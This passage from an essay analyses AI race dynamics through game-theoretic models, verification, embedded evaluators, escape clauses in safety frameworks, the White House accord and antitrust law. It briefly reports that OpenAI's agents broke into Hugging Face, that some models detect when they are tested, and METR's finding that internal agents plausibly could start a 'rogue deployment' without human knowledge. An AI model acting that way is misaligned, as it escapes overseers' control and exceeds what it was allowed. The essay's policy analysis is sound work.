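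A firm that secretly switches to full speed therefore has a period of length *L* to pull ahead before its rival responds. It keeps the lead afterwards because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it. If the danger is in the middle region, where both racing and pacing can be equilibria, pacing survives only if *L* is at most *L\**, the length at which secret racing and pacing are equally valuable to the firm.

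With the numbers from the previous section's example (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5) and a constant hazard λ, their formula reduces to

(1 − *x*)/(1.5 + λ) + *x*/(2 + λ) = 0.4, where *x* = e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L\**).

The left side is the value of racing in secret. Its first term covers the time before the rival notices, and its second term covers the time after. The 0.4 on the right is the value of joint pacing. Lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 raises *x* from 0.232 to 0.832 and lowers *L\** from about 0.61 to about 0.09.

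| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

These lags are in the model's own units of time, with no conversion to months. One unit is a long time for the firms, because at a discount rate of 3 they value a payoff one unit away at 5 percent of the same payoff today.

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that races unseen for 0.61 units of time gains a lead of about 0.3 in capability. From then on, its profits are about 36 percent higher than if the two firms were level, which is just enough to offset the danger it has brought on itself. At a hazard of 0.6, the danger is a weaker deterrent, so even a small head start makes racing worthwhile. At 1.0 or above, racing is so dangerous that a firm would gain nothing by it even if its rival never noticed.

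Developers that think the danger is moderate therefore need the fastest monitoring. But if they judge the need for monitoring by the size of the danger, they are also the least likely to pay for it.

It is a strong assumption that an unreleased system is harmless and earns nothing. A developer can use a hidden model to speed up its own research, which gives it a reason to race that the formula leaves out. This would make pacing harder to sustain than the table suggests. An internal system might also do damage before anyone outside knows it exists. That might make pacing easier to sustain, since a firm that raced in secret would face the danger sooner.

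### When a rival does not know that the race is over

Delays in learning what a rival has done can also hide good conduct. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop at full speed until each decides to stop for good. Only further development creates danger, so once both have stopped, they keep their profits safely. A firm that stops first falls behind and remains in danger until its rival learns of the stop and stops too. The news arrives after a random delay that averages 1/ω.

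In their example, the danger is high enough that each firm would rather stop if the other did. If news travels slowly, there is still an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. That equilibrium disappears once the rate of news, ω, exceeds

*r*α/(λ − α + β).

The symbols mean the same as in the pacing model. With *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, the threshold is 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 time units.

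That requirement is very lenient. At a hazard of 1, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average, so with a lag of 15 units the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of learning about the stop in time. Stopping first is still worth the risk because, per unit of current profit, joint safety is worth 10 and a race to the end is worth about 1.2. When both firms know that the danger is great, even poor monitoring may be enough to end a race.

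Faster news can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks the other may never be willing to stop. With quick news, a firm can keep racing until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. If both wait for confirmation, neither stops. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. They can still agree to stop together if the average lag is more than about 2.3 units. If the lag is between roughly 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.6, one firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will follow almost at once.

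At least with these numbers, this happens only when trust is very low. The dangerous gap closes once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that the other is willing to stop.

### The agreement clock

A delay in detecting a breach may be short enough when an agreement begins but too long later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up. The leader has those 12 months, which Gan calls the response window, to discover a secret advance and restart its own programme.

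Both countries freeze their capabilities during the pause, but they keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that begins late in the pause therefore has more chips than one that begins early, and takes less time to reach the frozen frontier. The response window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

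To see when the agreement fails, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. For either country, cooperation is worth 2.5, an undiscovered advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country whose secret advance is discovered within the window ends up in the open race. It therefore expects to gain nothing by cheating if the chance of discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 percent. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 for every finding per month it is expected to produce, and neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the extra payoff from cooperating instead of racing. The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months long, and it shrinks to that length in month 18.9.

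| Terms of the agreement | Window needed, in months | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | month 31.8 |

Matched safety research extends the agreement because it makes cooperation safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because the pause is due to end at 36 months and the planned restart would then come before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the baseline, no agreement is possible even at the start.

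Gan presents these dates as results of the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates change considerably with those inputs. Month 18.9 becomes month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. The calculation also holds the follower's time to respond to the leader at 12 months. The window shrinks because computing power grows while capabilities stand still, so this result depends much less on the exact numbers.

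The model is about countries, but one of its variations is relevant to companies. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the baseline cost. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer than that. For rivals that are level, cooperation depends on how large a secret lead would have to be to settle the contest. Gan finds that no agreement can start if six months of progress is enough, but that cooperation can last until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months of progress.

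A 32 percent chance of discovery deters a rival that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a secret advance still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding, and a rival more willing to gamble might try it. The leader's threat to resume racing also has to be believable. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather be overtaken than resume racing. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

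### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a well-known case of a strong norm with almost no means of detecting a breach. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no body to carry out inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

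The Soviet Union was among the treaty's first signatories, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme the world had seen, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force.

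Without inspections, honest parties also could not prove that they were complying. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former senior official of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. An inspectorate could have exposed the Soviet programme and also removed one of the excuses for it.

The norm survived this hidden breach, however. The United States did not resume its offensive programme when it began to suspect the Soviet one, and most governments went on treating such weapons as illegitimate. The case is therefore better evidence that an unverified norm can fail to restrain a determined violator than that such a norm will collapse. AI developers would also find it harder to hide a breach for 17 years, since their staff can resign and talk, and they have to release products to make money.

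### What outsiders can observe

Some breaches of the shared safety norms are easier to see than others. If a developer releases a model without a system card, anyone can see that the same day. But the public may never find out that a developer ran its tests carelessly, or trained at full speed after promising to slow down.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could check that nobody is doing AI research that a treaty bans. Most are candidates rather than working systems.

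| Aimed at | Number | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | small projects leave few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | resident auditors, automated code review, records, signed statements by staff | undeclared work elsewhere |
| Use of known chips | 5 | review of training runs, monitoring of what models are asked to do | chips nobody has declared |
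| Spread of models and methods | 3 | better security for model weights, algorithms and data | these prevent breaches more than they detect them |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher includes them because they would still give other countries more confidence that nobody was cheating.

Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from work that needed fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a violator that wants to reach the frontier will eventually need far more chips, which makes the breach harder to hide as it progresses.

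Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to reveal secret projects. The same kinds of source exposed Biopreparat. Money can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, once AI systems can do most research, a secret project will need chips but few people, and there may be nobody left to report it.

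Many of the methods on the list require the powers of a state. Rival companies can't search each other's offices or send in undercover agents. They could accept resident auditors, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also keep records for later inspection, or have five or more employees from different departments regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. Scher considers such statements inexpensive but useless against a highly competent deceiver.

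Outsiders can also test a developer's models. If a developer has promised to slow down and its next model is much better than expected, it may have broken the promise. Such a result is only a reason to investigate further, because nobody can predict precisely how much a given amount of work will improve a model, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. A developer that kept its best model internal would avoid the test unless it gave testers access.

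### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with standing access to a developer's unreleased models and internal work. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators of this kind in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh mention such evaluators as a way to shorten the lag in their model, because rivals would no longer have to wait for a release to see a firm's progress.

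The usual tests before release shorten this delay much less, because outside testers who first see a model when it is almost finished learn of it only weeks before the public does. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of developers' and testers' reports, METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and tested it for three. METR is an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

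An evaluator with standing access could see a model during training and find out whether a failed test had led to a delay. It could also compare what the developer published with the results the developer's staff had seen. It would be much less likely to notice experiments on a few rented chips or work the developer had moved to a partner, and it could not observe a company that refused to give it access.

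METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing to an industry-wide trial. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out the plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the pilot, in which METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and received confidential information about how staff used them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a tester also spent three weeks inside Anthropic.

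METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing. This casts doubt on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a system creates no danger until it is released. It also suggests that outsiders can learn important things about unreleased models when developers cooperate.

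The pilot was a slow way to catch breaches. METR assessed the companies between 16 February and 16 March, and its *Featured Research* page dates the report to 19 May. A rival that relied on the report would have waited 92 days to learn of a breach that happened on the first day of the assessment. A second exercise ran from August to October, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so a breach that began in April and ended in July would have happened between the two exercises. METR designed the pilot to assess the risk from AI agents, not to check whether companies kept their promises, and an evaluator with permanent access could work faster.

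The evaluator also has to be able to report a breach to someone other than the company responsible. METR (2026) gave each company a private report and let it decide which confidential evidence about it could appear in the public one, though the companies had no control over METR's conclusions. METR also stated that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies had held back nothing important to those conclusions. That arrangement is reasonable for a study of risk, but for deterrence the detection lag ends only when rivals know about the breach. An evaluator that may tell only the company responsible does not shorten that lag.

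METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models. A developer that dislikes a finding could withdraw access and make the next evaluation harder, unless its promise or a law prevents this.

### The cost of openness

In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman raised a more basic objection to verification. In Gan's summary, they argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to show that a country is complying can also threaten its security. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the permitted ones are.

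The biological weapons treaty later ran into this difficulty. It had no inspections, so in the 1990s its members negotiated a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk and still not catch violators reliably.

An AI developer has similar worries. Its advantage over its rivals may come from a few training methods, and as Scher points out, such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. An auditor could remember one without copying any files. Each additional person with access to a model's weights also gives thieves another way to steal them.

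Scher proposes having an AI system read all of a developer's code and experiment records and pass on only what matters for compliance, such as a warning that a program contains a forbidden training method. Human inspectors would never see the rest. They would still have to make sure that the review took place every time and covered everything, and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the system.

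Developers can also limit what they have to reveal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm reacts only to how capable its rival's systems are, so an evaluator could report that without revealing how the rival built them. METR's pilot offers some practical support for this, since four competitors gave the same organisation access to their internal models without giving each other access. But knowing a rival's capability level is enough only if the promise was about speed. To check whether a developer had tested a model properly, the evaluator would need to see how the developer ran the tests.

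Partial openness may also be enough, because in Gan's example a one-in-three chance of discovery already deters cheating. But the example counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the secrets it might expose. If the risk of exposure raised the cost of monitoring by about three quarters, from 27 to more than 47 per unit, neither country would agree to a pause.

The objection is weaker for two American companies than for an American company and a Chinese one. Anthropic and OpenAI can hire the same evaluator, bind it with a confidentiality contract and sue it in the same courts if it leaks. A Chinese developer that admitted an American evaluator would have to consider what the evaluator might tell the US government, which no contract could control.

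## What makes a safety promise binding

An evaluator who finds a breach deters nobody unless the developer then suffers for it. A promise is binding when a developer tempted to break it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. That temptation may come years after the promise. Keeping a promise can be expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Delaying a release to keep a promise can cost far more.

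In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer that races for one round against a restrained rival gains 2. Suppose others discover the breach with probability *q* and the developer loses *C* after *k* rounds. It will keep its promise if *q*δᵏ*C* is greater than 2. With an even chance of discovery, a delay of six rounds and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the loss has to exceed about 7.5. A large penalty can therefore be a weak deterrent if it is slow or unlikely, and developers also have ways to avoid penalties entirely.

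### Reputation, contracts and ownership

Customers, journalists and investors can punish a company within days of a broken promise, without a court. When OpenAI published a clause in April 2025 that let it relax its safety requirements in response to a rival, critics objected immediately, as Fortune (2025) reported. But attention fades, and buyers have trouble judging how safe a model is, so few may leave. Public pressure enforces clear promises best because everyone can see when they are broken. A company that promised a report with every model can't hide that it published none, but one that promised "sufficient" safeguards can argue that it provided them.

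Outsiders can't hold a company to rules they have never seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting with the leading developers in August 2026 about a voluntary framework for frontier models.

Putting a safety promise in a contract helps only if the party that can sue over a breach wants the promise kept. According to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026), Anthropic wanted contractual limits on how the US military used its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and would deal only with companies that accepted that term. Anthropic therefore had to risk losing a major customer to keep its limits. A hospital or bank might instead demand safety tests and prompt notice of incidents. Even then, the developer and the customer can agree to amend the contract at any time without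 asking the public.

Some developers have tried to give control over releases to people who don't profit from them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required that a safety committee of its non-profit parent have the power to halt a release. Such a committee can act before any harm occurs, but its members need to be able to keep their seats when the people they overrule fight back. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

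Courts are a slow remedy when a company abandons its original purpose. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had done so. The trial began only in spring 2026, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted.

### Staff and auditors

Employees can resign the day they learn of a breach, and a developer may need months to replace them. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its staff protested. In 2026 it signed another deal with the Pentagon, and Transformer reported that this blindsided and enraged some employees. Staff who learn of a decision only afterwards can still punish the company for it, but they have lost their best chance to prevent it.

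Companies can also make it expensive for employees to leave or speak out. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Staff also don't always use their power on the side of caution. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to resign, and their threat defeated the only body that could have stopped the company, although the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and not of breaking a safety rule.

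An outside auditor relies on others to penalize a developer that breaks its promise. If the auditor can publish, rivals and customers may act on a finding within days, but the developer often decides whether an audit happens. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) makes the broader point that safety testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

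A developer can also avoid being constrained by its safety promise by choosing an easy standard. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares safety audits with financial ones. In the United States, a separate non-profit board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to. AI developers write their own safety rules, so an auditor could truthfully certify full compliance with a policy that requires very little.

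OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. Readers could then judge how demanding a test was, but they would still need a rule for which results should stop a release.

### What the escape clauses allow

An escape clause names the conditions under which a promise lapses or the promisor may loosen it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 distinguishes High from Critical capability. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The escape clause applies if another developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area of risk, on these conditions:

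- It has "rigorously confirmed" what the rival did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The duty to acknowledge the change is the strongest of these, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The others leave most of the judgment to OpenAI, whose leadership decides after an internal advisory group makes recommendations. The shorter announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival's release of a system, but the full clause also covers systems a rival has developed and not released. Those are much harder to confirm because of the detection lag.

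A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI invoking the escape clause. When the advisory group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that risk is high, the new model adds less to it, and the group could accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI would not be adjusting its requirements in that case, so it is unclear whether the company would have to announce anything beyond the reasoning it promises to publish for major releases.

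The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used if-then rules. If a model reached a given capability, the company had to have a given safeguard in place or pause. But in the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk.

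Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception is much broader than the older clause, which let Anthropic relax its commitments only if a rival behaved dangerously. Now a rival only has to be close behind, as OpenAI was in October 2026, however careful it is.

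Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason for the change that was not only about competition. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Still, if a company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and crossing it would be ruinous, the easiest way to avoid ruin is to find that the model has not crossed it. In that case, a stricter promise may distort the tests more than it slows the company.

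Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited competition, saying the company could not bind itself alone while others were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and suppliers who pay for training would not accept the lost returns.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework came with a warning that Google's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month did not mention rivals' conduct, but it had a similar effect because its thresholds concerned dangers that a model would "uniquely" enable. A danger that a competitor's model already posed might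 therefore no longer count.

xAI set a numerical limit in August 2025, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. When a coding model exceeded the limit, the company said the rule did not apply to coding models. A precise number had not settled which models it covered.

### Two readings of a conditional promise

A promise can be easier to believe if it is conditional. In the assurance game, a developer that has promised to hold back whatever its rival does gets 0 if the rival races, but would get 2 by racing too. It will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2. A developer that has promised to hold back only as long as its rival does is free to race if the rival races. While the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4 and racing 3, so the developer keeps its promise without any penalty.

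This argument fails in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A developer still gains 2 by racing against a restrained rival, so the conditional promise needs the same penalty as the unconditional one. How far to trust a conditional promise therefore depends on which game the developer is in, and rivals can't tell that from the promise's wording.

Even in the assurance game, conditional promises may not prevent a race. If two developers make conditional promises and doubt each other, both may race without breaking their promises. An unconditional promise would end the doubt if the rival believed it, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back does best by holding back too.

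With more developers, one defection can release everyone. Suppose six companies each promise to hold back only while all the others do, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of breaching in a given year. The arrangement has a 53 percent chance of surviving the year. If the promises were unconditional, a single breach would leave the other five companies still holding back.

OpenAI's clause limits how far it can lower its safeguards, since it must remain more protective than the offender. But if several companies had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. Each might truthfully say that its own change added little risk, but if five companies each raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point, together they raise it by five.

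A safer clause would let an outsider decide whether the condition had been met, allow only a proportionate response, and restore the safeguards once the rival complied. The developers would also have to agree on what to measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their AI crossed a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

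OpenAI suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from internal code. Two rivals that relied on such figures could each sincerely believe the other had crossed the line first.

### The White House accord

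President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor then checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

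The companies also acknowledged that these measures might later become law, and committed to them regardless, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. None of the four layers is a promise to delay a model. A company can comply with the whole accord while developing at full speed, so the accord doesn't need an escape clause about rivals.

On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set dates. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By that date the companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

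The wording is firmer for some steps than for others. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year will plainly have missed a deadline, but one whose committee doesn't meet until March can say that it aimed for January. The order is also odd, since the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, and there is no date for finishing an audit.

Companies face no penalty for missing the task force's deadlines, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", while Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor or single test method, and the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. The auditors report to the board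 committees, so rivals may never see their findings.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability: others must be able to observe an actor's conduct, a competent body must be able to demand reasons for it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A determined board committee could do all this inside one company, but no outside body can do it under the accord. Rost also rates six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments by developers as the weakest institutional design among them, though these ratings are one analyst's judgments.

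### When the law enforces a promise

A voluntary promise can later become legally enforceable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. It charged Facebook in 2011 with breaking its privacy promises, put the company under an order, and in 2019 imposed a $5 billion penalty for violating that order. The FTC could enforce a safety promise in the same way, though eight years would be too slow to affect a race between models. Developers also have a legal reason to prefer words such as "aim" and "may", because vague statements are hard to prove deceptive.

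Governments can also apply pressure without a statute. Transformer cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Officials can make such a request within weeks, but they can withdraw it just as quickly or make it to only one company.

Statutes attach known penalties to some of the shared norms.

| Law | Main duty on the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
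|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

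The European law is the most binding. It requires companies to reduce risk regardless of what they have promised. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026 and can also order them to withdraw a model, whereas in California and New York the attorney general has to bring a case. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company earned enough to cover California's maximum fine in less than half an hour, while a European fine of 3 percent would have been about $600 million. A fixed maximum also deters less as revenues grow.

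California's law legally binds companies to the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to publish less demanding ones. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

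In May, OpenAI (2026) published its own Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Its Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond legal requirements, and those may remain voluntary too. California can penalize a developer for breaking a promise in the framework it filed, but the developer can withdraw the promise without penalty if it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days.

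Minimum standards in the law would close that gap, but legislators might choose the wrong ones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a compromise in which governments set the outcomes companies must achieve, and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods.

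Developers can also hope that Congress will override the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks in their place. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would instead write much of the Californian and New York approach into federal law, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Until Congress decides, developers can't be sure how long the state penalties will last.

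### Voluntary promises with sanctions

Han and colleagues, whose three zones of risk appeared earlier, model voluntary safety agreements backed by sanctions. Before the race, two developers can agree to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but the other developer or an outside institution sanctions one that accepts and then cheats.

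In the earlier example from the dilemma zone, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.375 each. If one developer refuses to sign and develops unsafely, a partner that develops safely only under an agreement will develop unsafely too, and the refuser gets 0.375. A developer facing such a partner therefore does better by signing and keeping the agreement, as long as the agreement itself reduces its payoff by less than 0.125.

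A developer that cheated without being punished would get 0.75. The sanction in the model slows the cheater's development, and in this example it deters cheating only if it removes the entire speed advantage. A cheater that is still faster than a safe developer gets more than the 0.5 from keeping the agreement.

Han and colleagues report that voluntary commitments backed by sanctions lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario of a short race. In the dilemma zone, they also produce more safety than punishment alone. The promises don't work without enforcement. If developers enforce them themselves, the one who punishes also loses speed, so each would prefer that someone else do it. Enforcement by an outside institution avoids this problem.

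The White House accord resembles a version of the model with no sanction. It would match the full model more closely if it included a penalty that slowed the violator, such as a ban on releasing its AI model or the loss of access to computing power. A fine might not be enough, because a rich company could pay it and keep its lead.

The model has two developers, and cheating comes to light after a round. It also leaves a developer that refuses to sign unbound. This works with two developers because the other can respond. With many developers, one that refuses may endanger everyone, including the companies that signed.

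### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it hard for two developers to bind each other by contract, for example by agreeing that whoever races first pays the other a large sum. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without examining its benefits. Managers can go to prison, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. Courts would also refuse to enforce a contract that violated the Act.

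Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and said that exceptions were a matter for Congress. Government approval may not help much either. In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, and held that approval from officials who lacked authority from Congress would not have given the companies immunity.

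These cases allow some cooperation on safety. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common technical standard against its harm to competition, so developers have more room to agree on how to test a model than on when to release it. A rule that nobody releases a model until it passes a shared test falls between the two, and courts have not decided such a case for frontier AI. They would be more likely to uphold the rule if the test were objective and outsiders helped to write it.

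European law leaves more room for agreements between competitors that benefit the public. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

Each developer can slow down on its own, so separate promises carry less antitrust risk than joint ones. But a developer that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do may still be accused of inviting a cartel. Developers already face suspicion about their motives for slowing down. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* links to a report of accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress, with a headline question about whether the motive is safety or market control.

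Congress could create an antitrust exemption. One model is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies.

Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, even if it reduces competition. Obeying that law would not be an agreement between them. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI said commercial and national incentives are hard to escape and called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. On 30 November 2026, Amodei presented legislative proposals on the pace of development. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits a few hours later but, as InfoCom notes, did not specify who would enforce them or what part governments would play.

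## How strong the norms are, judged by the record

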